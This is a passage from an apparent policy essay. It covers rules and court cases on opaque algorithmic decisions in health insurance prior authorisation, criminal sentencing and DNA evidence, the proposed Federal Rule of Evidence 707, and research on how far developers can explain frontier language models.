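| Medicare Advantage coverage rules | A decision based on the individual patient, with a clinician involved | January 2024 |
| California's SB 1120 | A decision by a licensed physician or other competent health professional | 1 January 2025 |
| Federal prior authorisation rule | A specific reason | 2026 |

The most explicit law is the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024). It allows an insurer's staff to approve a request, but only a licensed physician, or a licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues involved", may refuse or modify one on grounds of medical necessity. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on those grounds, and it must use the patient's own history and circumstances, not only data about a group.

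California lawmakers regulated health insurers' use of AI partly because its reasoning can be opaque. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120 (Becker)* (2024) warned that the inferences AI draws are "often inscrutable" and can hide bias behind an appearance of neutrality. The legislature required a clinician to make the decision to refuse coverage, but it did not require insurers to use software that people can understand. Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* notes that the law also added disclosure and audit requirements.

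It is less certain whether software may approve a request by itself. DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024) summarises the law as letting only a licensed professional determine medical necessity, which could include approvals. The law is better read as allowing automatic approval, because unlicensed staff may approve requests and the list of things software may not do leaves approval out. Reed Smith (2024) calls the law "both prescriptive and vague" and adds that insurers who break it may face civil and criminal penalties.

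From 2026, the federal prior authorisation rule requires covered payers to give a specific reason for each refusal, according to McDermott+'s *CMS Releases Advancing Interoperability and Improving Prior Authorization Processes Final Rule* (2024). The payers listed in the California Hospital Association's *HPA Summary CMS Final Rule on Interoperability and Prior Authorization* (2024) include Medicare Advantage plans, Medicaid and children's health programmes, and plans sold on the federal insurance exchanges, but not employer plans.

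The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which wrote the rule, declined to define "specific reason". According to Manatt's *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs*, the agency suggested that a payer could refer to the plan provisions behind the refusal. This seems less strict than the rule for credit refusals, which requires a lender to name the factors it actually used. A patient who learns which provision she failed to meet may still not know what in her records counted against her. The rule also excludes drugs. From January 2027, payers' electronic systems must also include the reason, according to CMS (2024).

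Medicare Advantage plans must base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including her medical history and her doctor's recommendations. In February 2024, CMS issued guidance applying this rule to algorithms. According to Reed Smith, plans may use AI to assist with coverage decisions as long as human professionals are involved in judging medical necessity. In one example from the guidance, a plan may consult software that predicts how long a patient will need care, but may not end coverage because of the prediction alone.

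Federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage, so a Californian in one of these plans probably cannot rely on SB 1120. CMS proposed further rules on AI in these plans in late 2024 but did not adopt them in its April 2025 rule. In 2025, Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws limiting the use of AI in refusals by the insurers they regulate. Arizona's HB 2175 requires a medical director to review each refusal on grounds of medical necessity and to exercise independent judgement, not just follow someone else's recommendation.

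### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorisation before 2026. Potter puts the 2023 total at fewer than 400,000 reviews, about one for every hundred people in the programme. Under the WISeR pilot, which began in six states in January 2026, technology companies review requests for selected services, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. The companies may use AI to process requests, but only a licensed clinician may decide that a service does not meet Medicare's requirements.

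CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for quality, so the clinician who checks the software works for a business that can earn more when she refuses more requests. To see whether she is an effective check, CMS could publish how often clinicians approve requests that the software had marked for refusal, since an overall refusal rate would not show this.

### What nH Predict does

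The dispute over a tool called nH Predict shows that it can be hard to establish who decided to refuse coverage. The tool belongs to naviHealth, a UnitedHealth company that reviews post-hospital care for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), it compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients to estimate how long the patient will need care and when they should go home.

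One of the patients was Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. Potter writes that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors. They say the company set a target of keeping nursing facility stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the predictions. They also allege that when patients and doctors asked for the tool's reports, employees refused because the information was proprietary.

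UnitedHealth denies relying on nH Predict to refuse care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning tool that also estimates how much function a patient may regain and what help she will need at home. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not refuse it. If a coordinator cannot establish that care is necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians. UnitedHealth says that only these directors refuse care.

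By the company's account, its process already has the structure that California requires. But the company also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a patient's care, though they make the final choice. The tool could therefore affect a refusal even if the doctor never sees the prediction. Suppose two patients each need 20 days of care, and the tool predicts 14 days for one and 20 for the other. If coordinators follow the predictions, they will review the first patient's care six days earlier than the second's, and a doctor might wrongly end the first patient's coverage. The doctor would have their own reasons for the refusal, but those reasons would not explain why the review took place on day 14.

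### What the court has allowed

The plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in November 2023 with seven claims under state law. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (February 2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five because federal Medicare law overrides them. It let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make decisions, and the court could examine whether the company kept that promise without deciding what care Medicare should cover.

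Patients must normally finish Medicare's four-level appeals process before suing, and none of the plaintiffs had. The judge waived the requirement, partly because the plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth issued new refusals to patients who won their appeals, and that it paid any claim that got close to a final ruling. At that stage he had to assume the allegations were true, so the waiver is not a finding that UnitedHealth did these things.

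The remaining claims concern who made the decisions, not whether anyone can explain the model, and this affected what evidence the plaintiffs could get. A magistrate judge's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also produce records on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators, and on its internal AI review board. It does not have to produce the tool's source code, data or rules.

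This is a sensible way to investigate whether people made the decisions. The source code might show how the tool reached a prediction of 14 days, but an emailed instruction to a coordinator not to exceed 14 days would be much better evidence that the prediction determined the outcome.

The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true. In September 2026 it allowed UnitedHealth to amend its defence and extended the deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence to 14 October, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed that month, again denies the central allegations and notes that the court has not certified a class. The plaintiffs therefore cannot yet sue on behalf of other members. They want compensation on the theory that members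 overpaid for their insurance, according to their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

### The alleged 90% error rate

The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth knew nH Predict had a 90% error rate. The plaintiffs infer this figure from appeals rather than from measuring the model's predictions. They allege "upon information and belief", meaning without claiming direct knowledge, that more than 90% of refusals are reversed through internal appeals or by federal administrative judges. UnitedHealth denies this and says the figure appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market.

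Even if the reversal rate is accurate, it covers only the refusals that patients challenged. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and some win because their doctors send records the insurer had not seen. If UnitedHealth paid late-stage claims to avoid a final ruling, as the plaintiffs allege, that would raise the reversal rate further.

The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. That number comes from a study of plans sold on the insurance exchanges, which are a different market. In Medicare Advantage in 2023, Potter reports, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of refused requests and won more than 80% of those appeals. Applied to 3.2 million refusals, these figures give:

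| | Number | Share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed and reversed | About 307,000 | 9.6% |
| Appealed and upheld | About 77,000 | 2.4% |
| Never appealed | About 2.8 million | 88% |

Insurers or appeal bodies reversed roughly one refusal in ten. The share of wrong refusals could be much higher, because nobody reviewed the 2.8 million that patients did not appeal. These figures cover every Medicare Advantage insurer, whether or not it used AI, so they are weak evidence about nH Predict.

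Reviewing a random sample of refusals avoids the bias that arises because only some patients appeal. In 2022 the federal health department's inspector general published a review of a sample of refusals made by 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers in June 2019. It found that 13% of the refused prior authorisation requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. UnitedHealth began using nH Predict for these plans in July 2019, so the review does not measure the tool's effect. But the same method would work for nH Predict, and the results would be far more informative than the reversal rate.

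### What would show that a human decided

Reversal rates and accuracy audits cannot show whether a doctor or the software decided to refuse coverage, because either can make correct or incorrect refusals. Other types of evidence can help, but each has limits.

A very short review can show that a doctor did not really make the decision. A lawsuit against Cigna, another large insurer, alleges that its doctors used a system called PxDx to refuse claims in batches, at about one per second. If that is true, the doctors could not have read the patients' records. A longer review does not prove that the doctor made the decision, because a doctor can spend ten minutes looking for reasons to support the software's decision.

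An auditor can also compare the number of reviewers with their workload. If naviHealth's 122 medical directors each spent 1,800 hours a year on reviews, they would have about 220,000 hours in total. That would allow a little over an hour per case for 200,000 cases, but less than seven minutes per case for two million. The auditor would need to count the cases that doctors approved as well as those they refused.

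The *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for claims for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. The increase followed the introduction of the nH Predict tool, but naviHealth took over reviewing these claims at the same time, so its staff and procedures could have raised the refusal rate without the tool.

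Agreement between the software and the final decisions is more direct evidence, particularly if the insurer rewards it. For a predicted stay of 17 days, a 1% margin is about four hours, which is too narrow to apply sensibly to each patient. The alleged target presumably concerned averages, so some patients could stay longer if others left earlier. It would still put pressure on staff who thought most of their patients needed more time.

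Close agreement could also mean that the predictions were good. The hidden-score test suggested earlier for loan officers could distinguish between the two explanations. The insurer would have to hide the prediction from both the doctors and the coordinators who schedule reviews, or the test would miss the effect of an early review.

None of the three rules requires such a test. The federal rule does make payers publish figures about their prior authorisation decisions, with the first due by 31 March 2026, TechTarget reports. But a payer can combine all its decisions in these figures, so the figures don't show how often a clinician disagreed with the software. A regulator could ask for that number separately, along with the time clinicians spent on each refusal.

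## Criminal justice: risk scores and DNA software

A judge in Wisconsin may consider a risk score even if neither she nor the defendant can examine how it was calculated, as long as the score doesn't decide the sentence. American courts take a different approach to software that interprets DNA, because a jury may convict someone largely on its output. They ask whether tests have shown that the software works, but disagree about whether the defence may also inspect the code.

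### The Loomis case

The best-known American ruling on secret risk scores is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any role but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report on his background with a COMPAS assessment attached. The judge refused him probation and gave him two consecutive sentences totalling 11 years, six in prison and five under supervision.

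COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate him from one to ten on three scales: pretrial risk, risk of reoffending and risk of violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. A high score means that a defendant resembles people who often reoffend, but it doesn't estimate his own chance of reoffending. According to Wisconsin's corrections department, a person with no violent offences can score medium or high on the violence scale if he is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision before.

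Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret. Loomis could see his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 previous arrests. He could have corrected a wrong answer, but he couldn't find out how much each answer had affected his scores.

Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. Defendants in Wisconsin have a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and he couldn't check the score's accuracy without knowing how Northpointe had calculated it. He also objected that COMPAS judged him by group data and took his sex into account.

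The court rejected all three arguments with no dissents. It noted that Loomis could check the answers and argue that other evidence contradicted the scores, and that the sentencing judge had seen the same report he had. It accepted the use of group data alongside other information about the defendant, and thought including sex made the scores more accurate.

But the court limited what judges may do with the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A score may help a judge decide whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but it may not be the determining factor. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report that includes a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

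- Northpointe has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

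### How much weight an unexplained score deserves

Under this ruling, the judge has to explain the sentence but not the score. If the judge's other reasons are enough to support the sentence, the defendant has received reasons for it even though the score remains unexplained. France's rule for public bodies similarly lets an official consult an opaque algorithm and then decide for herself.

The court expected the warnings to help judges decide how much weight to give a score. A judge can do that without the formula if she knows how often Wisconsin defendants with a given score reoffend. But there was no Wisconsin study, so judges had neither an explanation of the score nor a local test of its accuracy. Results from elsewhere conflicted. A New York study found COMPAS 71% accurate, but in 2007 reviewers in California could not recommend using it for individuals. A second California study, in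 2010, found the general scale adequate but the violence scale inadequate.

Two of the justices who agreed with the result had reservations. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed in a separate opinion that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get," yet it had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe.

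Freeman argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* (2016) that the court had failed to protect defendants' due process rights. A 2017 comment in the Harvard Law Review criticised the warnings for encouraging judges to be sceptical without indicating how sceptical to be. That criticism seems right, because a judge cannot work out from a warning that "some studies have raised questions" whether a score of eight should be a seven or a four.

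It is also hard to know whether a judge has followed the ruling. At sentencing, Loomis's judge named the risk assessment among his reasons for refusing probation. After Loomis challenged the sentence, the judge said he would have imposed the same one without the score, and the Supreme Court concluded that he had given it "little or no weight". The judge may well have been right, but people are poor at judging what influenced them. Judges need the score only if it sometimes changes a sentence, which would mean that some defendants are in prison because of a number that nobody in court could explain.

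The court's defenders can reply that judges often use evidence that can change a sentence but doesn't determine it alone, such as a probation officer's impression of the defendant, but a defence lawyer can question the officer. Judges could reduce the problem by writing down a provisional sentence before they see the score, as suggested earlier for loan officers, and then explaining any change.

Research on other tools suggests that risk scores affect sentences. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines Virginia, where judges receive a risk score for some people convicted of nonviolent crimes. Judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, though they often departed from the tool's recommendation, especially to be lenient to young defendants. Neither imprisonment nor reoffending fell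 detectably.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a score used for bail decisions by showing the judge the score and its recommendation in only some cases. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions to impose cash bail. The score's formula is public, so publishing a formula does not by itself make a score useful to judges.

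### COMPAS compared with untrained people

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, tested whether COMPAS predicted reoffending better than ordinary people could. They wrote short descriptions of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, giving sex, age and criminal history but not race. They recruited 400 people online, and each read 50 descriptions and predicted who would reoffend within two years. After each answer, they were told whether they were right.

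The researchers also built their own simple model from just two facts, age and number of previous convictions.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Typical untrained person | 64% |
| Majority vote of 20 untrained people | 67% |
| COMPAS | 65% |
| Model with two facts | 67% |

About 45% of defendants in the Broward County data reoffended, so someone who predicted that nobody would reoffend would have been right 55% of the time. COMPAS was only about ten percentage points more accurate than that.

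Dressel and Farid describe COMPAS as having 137 features. The company replied that its risk score uses only six, and that the other questions serve a separate assessment of the offender's needs. Outsiders couldn't verify how many features the score uses. Abrahamson had already cited a study in which four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests) did as well as COMPAS. Results like these are part of the case for Rudin's proposed mandate.

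The finding about untrained people has held up less well. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* and got nearly identical results under similar conditions. But algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants weren't told after each answer whether they had been right. Judges rarely get such feedback, so this version is closer to their work. Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study disputed the new results.

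Lin and colleagues give courts a reason to use statistical methods, but not a reason to use secret ones, because a published points score is also a statistical method.

### How software interprets mixed DNA

A DNA sample from one person is usually easy to interpret. A sample from a gun or a door handle may contain traces from several people, in unequal amounts, and an analyst may not be able to tell whose is whose. Programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix calculate how strongly a mixture supports the claim that a suspect contributed to it. The result is a likelihood ratio:

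likelihood ratio = chance of this DNA result if the suspect contributed ÷ chance of this result if an unknown person did instead

Suppose a bloodstain comes from one person, and its DNA profile matches the suspect's. If the suspect left the blood, the probability of finding that profile is 1. If someone else did, the probability is 0.001, because one person in a thousand has that profile. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.001, or 1,000.

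The calculation is harder for a mixture of DNA from more than one person. Everyone has two copies of each DNA marker, and each copy can be one of several variants. Suppose a knife carries DNA from the victim and one other person, and at one marker the laboratory finds variants A, B and C. The victim has A and B, so the other person must have C, together with A, B or a second C. If each of these variants makes up a tenth of all copies in the population, 5% of people have one of those combinations. For a suspect who has A and C, the likelihood ratio at this marker is 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20.

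Now suppose the suspect has C and D instead. The laboratory didn't find D, but small samples sometimes lose a variant, so he could still be the contributor. The program has to estimate how often that happens:

| Assumed chance that a variant goes missing | Chance of the result if the suspect contributed | Chance if an unknown person did | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 9% | About 6% | 1.5 |
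| 1 in 50 | About 2% | About 5% | 0.4 |

The laboratory's data are the same in both rows, but the first ratio slightly favours the prosecution and the second favours the defence. Real programs also use the strength of the signal for each variant, and they multiply results across many markers, so an error in an assumption like this one can grow.

Juries can easily misread even a correct likelihood ratio of 1,000 as meaning that the suspect is 1,000 times more likely to be guilty than innocent. If 10,000 other men could equally well have left the DNA, and there is no other evidence, the odds that the suspect left it are 1,000 to 10,000, or about a 9% chance.

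### The range in which tests support the software

In September 2016 President Obama's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed several forensic methods, including software that interprets DNA mixtures. It considered the software a major improvement on analysts' subjective judgement. From published tests, PCAST concluded that the software appeared reliable for mixtures of up to three people in which each person contributed at least 20% of the DNA, provided the sample was large enough for the method. It wanted more evidence for other mixtures, preferably from researchers independent of the developers.

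PCAST thus accepted the method for some cases and considered it unproven for the rest. A validated range resembles coverage, but it describes which outputs are accurate rather than which ones anyone can explain. Even if 90% of a laboratory's samples fall within the range, that doesn't help a defendant whose sample falls outside it because it contains DNA from five people.

More testing can widen the range. In 2018 researchers led by Jo-Anne Bright, one of STRmix's developers, responded to PCAST by pooling tests from 31 laboratories on 2,825 mixtures of three to six people. They concluded that STRmix worked well on mixtures beyond PCAST's limits. Laboratories had run many tests, but a 2021 draft review by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, found too little publicly available data for outsiders to assess how reliably DNA mixtures were being interpreted.

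Courts have admitted results outside PCAST's range. In one case, police found a gun with DNA from three people, and STRmix linked only 7% of it to Daniel Gissantaner. A federal trial judge excluded the result, but in 2021 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision and left the remaining criticisms of the software for the jury to weigh. To do that, jurors need to know how STRmix has performed on contributors as small as 7%, because its record on easier mixtures could make the result look stronger than it is.

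### Two courts and one program's source code

Testing a program and reading its code are different ways of finding mistakes. In cases about the DNA program TrueAllele, two state courts reached different conclusions about whether the defence needs both.

In the New Jersey case State v. Pickett, prosecutors relied on TrueAllele's analysis of DNA from a ski mask and other evidence. Corey Pickett's lawyers wanted their own expert to read the source code before the trial judge decided whether to admit the results. The developer, Cybergenetics, offered an inspection under strict conditions, including liability of $1 million if the expert mishandled its secrets. It also argued that reading the code was pointless, because the roughly 170,000 lines would take eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour.

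The appeals court ordered access to TrueAllele's code in February 2021, under a protective order to keep it confidential. It reasoned that if only the developer could see how the program worked, the defence couldn't properly challenge its reliability and the judge couldn't properly assess it. The court ruled only on access and didn't decide whether TrueAllele was reliable.

In People v. Wakefield, New York's highest court upheld a murder conviction in April 2022 although John Wakefield's lawyers had never received the source code of TrueAllele, the DNA software used in the case. New York admits scientific evidence if the relevant scientists generally accept the method. The court found that validation studies and approval by the state's forensic science commission were enough to show that TrueAllele was generally accepted. It also rejected the argument that Wakefield had a constitutional right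 to confront the source code as a witness against him. His lawyers were able to cross-examine the program's creator, Mark Perlin.

The two courts disagree about whether good test results can replace inspection, but their decisions conflict less than they seem to, because one concerned preparation for a hearing and the other reviewed a completed trial. The New Jersey court has the better argument, at least where inspection is practical. A validation study shows how a program performed on the study's samples. It can miss an error that appears only with an unusual combination of data, and the defendant's sample may have that combination.

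New York City's medical examiner used its own DNA program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, in many criminal cases. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the city to give the code to a defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, who found that the program sometimes discarded data in a way that the city's published description didn't mention. The city maintained that its results were sound, but lawyers had been questioning its analysts for years without knowing that the program did this.

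### Which kinds of opacity inspection can cure

Opacity can come from secrecy, complexity or both, and inspection reliably cures only secrecy.

| System | Main cause of opacity | What inspection could show | What still needs testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Secrecy | How much each factor counts | Accuracy for local defendants |
| DNA software | Secrecy and complexity | Coding errors and undisclosed steps | Accuracy on similar mixtures |
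| Face recognition using a neural network | Complexity | How the developer trained it and set its thresholds | Error rates on similar photographs |

If Northpointe published its formula, a defence lawyer could probably recalculate her client's score and tell the judge, for instance, that most of it came from his age. An expert could check whether a DNA program's code does what the developer has described, but that wouldn't show whether the method itself is sound.

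In a 2016 New York murder case, TrueAllele gave an inconclusive result on DNA from under the victim's fingernail, while STRmix linked the same DNA to the defendant, Nick Hillary. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory hadn't validated the program for itself. Experts could have identified the assumptions that led to the different answers by reading both programs' code, but to find out which assumptions were better, they would have needed to test the programs on DNA samples from known contributors.

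The defence would learn very little from reading a neural network's internal values. Access would still be useful, because an expert could run the network on altered photographs or pictures of similar-looking people and measure how often it made mistakes. Courts should therefore ask what the defence may do with a program as well as what it may read.

### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires an expert's testimony to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. If a DNA analyst relies on STRmix, the judge can examine the software under this rule. The law is less clear when the witness is not an expert. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that, for example, no rule squarely stops a police officer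 from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. Its original text, which Law360 quotes, covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert. Such evidence would have to meet Rule 702's standards if they would apply to a human witness giving the same evidence. The text exempted "basic scientific instruments".

The committee responsible for the federal evidence rules published the proposal for comment in August 2025. It held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). The critics disagreed with one another about what was wrong:

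- The Justice Department thought that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal dealt with a speculative future problem, according to Williams (2026), in *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.
- The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, considered the rule too broad, as Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* notes.
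- The Washington Legal Foundation, a group that favours limits on litigation, warned that the rule would let in more unreliable evidence, not less, according to WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026).
- Others wanted standards written for machines, since Rule 702 uses the vocabulary of human experts.

The third objection, which deserves the most attention, is that a rule setting conditions for admitting AI output without an expert could encourage parties not to call one, and opposing lawyers cannot cross-examine a program. But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

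In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) rewrote the proposal, replacing "machine-generated" with a definition of artificial intelligence and adding a duty to notify the other side in advance. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In "exceptional circumstances", the judge could accept other proof of reliability.

Under the draft note that accompanies the new text, a judge should usually find that a party offering output from AI that nobody can explain hasn't shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by proving, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate.

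Judges would also consider whether the system had been tested in circumstances similar to the case, a question PCAST asked about DNA mixtures. They would consider whether the opposing party and independent evaluators had access to the system, and whether the opposing party had received enough information about how it works. Under the note, a judge should therefore weigh validation and inspection together instead of choosing one as the New York court did.

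Under this draft, it would matter little that a system could explain 90% of its outputs, because the judge has to decide whether to admit one particular output. If the system could explain that output, an expert could present the explanation along with evidence that it was faithful. If it couldn't, the party offering the output would need separate test results for outputs that the system can't explain.

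The proposal may never take effect. The committee agreed in May that the new version would need another round of public comment, but chose to consult technical experts first. The committee above it took no action in June. The evidence committee met again in Boston on 15 October and opened with a panel on deepfakes, according to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026). Bellin's abstract treats the original proposal as dead, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

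Rule 707 wouldn't have helped Loomis in any case. The rules of evidence generally don't apply at sentencing, in Wisconsin or in federal court, so a judge at sentencing can consider a score that she might have to exclude at trial.

### Challenging opaque decisions outside a trial

Pickett could ask a court for access to TrueAllele's source code because he had a lawyer, an expert and a pending trial. People affected by other decisions by public bodies often have none of these and may not know that software was involved. In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights warned in September 2026 that AI endangers people's right to an effective remedy against decisions about them, because there is too little transparency about how AI contributes to those decisions and a lack of effective ways to challenge them (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026).

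The committee wants a law requiring organisations to disclose when and how they use AI systems that can significantly affect people, and a single regulator that people can approach with concerns. It doesn't accept "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop'" as meaningful human involvement. The Wisconsin court was less strict, accepting a judge's assurance that a score had made no difference to the sentence he imposed.

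## Frontier models whose developers understand them only in part

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, can explain some of what their models do. None appears to have published a current figure for the share of outputs it can explain, and the main laws on frontier models do not require one. Those laws require developers to assess risks, publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and some also require testing or outside audits. A bank that uses a frontier model to refuse a loan must still give the applicant reasons, even though American guidance on bank models excludes generative AI.

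### What developers can explain

In March 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a method for tracing how a model reaches an answer. Researchers replace parts of the model with simpler components, most of which stand for a recognisable concept. They trace which components activate which others on a given prompt, then alter some of those concepts in the original model to see whether its answer changes as expected. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas activated components for Texas before it answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas concept with California inside the model, it answered Sacramento.

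The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts themselves and understood only part of what happened in each, so this figure doesn't measure how much of the model's behavior the method can explain. Anthropic acknowledged that the method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short, simple prompts, and that the analysis took people a few hours per prompt. At three hours each, explaining 100,000 outputs would take about 170 people working full-time for a year.

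Several newer studies examine individual neurons, the units inside a model that each take in many numbers and produce one. Researchers used to think that most neurons mixed unrelated concepts, so they trained second models to separate the concepts. In a 2023 project, OpenAI researchers could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by their most generous measure.

Cammarata, who started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has become much more optimistic. His October 2026 paper, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, examined the neurons in Qwen3-32B, a model anyone can download, and counted each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. It estimated that about 90% of these had one main job and another 7% had two related jobs. His team did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

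These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns against treating them as precise. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic may respond weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether it has one function depends on how much weight the researcher gives to weak responses and how broadly the researcher defines a function.

Goodfire also tested whether descriptions of neurons can predict what the neurons do, which is a much better test of a description than whether it sounds right. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to describe neurons in another open model, then gave the descriptions to a separate model. That model could tell passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Its word-by-word simulation of a neuron's stronger outputs made up for 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

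*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron responds both to the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

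The neurons in the Goodfire studies and the "John" example all come from open models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that outsiders can't tell whether Goodfire's techniques work on laboratories' unpublished designs, but expects at least some of the techniques to carry over.

Interpretability methods can also produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports this result for several popular methods applied to networks with random internal values. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans seemed to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. A developer that reports high coverage should therefore show that its method finds much less in a random network.

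### Why a share of neurons is not a share of decisions

A developer that understood 90% of a model's neurons could fully understand far fewer than 90% of its decisions, because each decision depends on many neurons. If ten neurons determined each decision, and the neurons the developer understood were scattered at random, it would understand all ten in only about 35% of decisions (0.9^10). If 50 neurons determined each decision, it would understand all of them in about 0.5% of decisions.

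*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models have to keep on each token, a word or part of a word, for their predictions to stay almost the same. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If researchers could explain all but 2% of those 286,000 neurons, the largest model would still use more than 5,000 unexplained neurons on every token.

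That arithmetic overstates the problem, because most of these neurons probably have little effect on any particular answer, and a good explanation can leave them out. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to trace the neurons that cause a particular behaviour, so a developer may be able to explain a decision without understanding the whole model.

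Someone could know what each neuron in a model does without knowing how the neurons work together to produce a decision. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong, although most of those neurons had something to do with the fact. A list of neurons also leaves out the parts of a language model that move information from one word to another.

A developer could measure coverage directly by trying to explain each output in a random sample from real use. It could then test each explanation by changing the model's internal values and seeing whether the output changed as predicted. Anthropic's figure of a quarter is closer to this kind of measurement than Cammarata's 90%, although it is older and comes from prompts the researchers picked.

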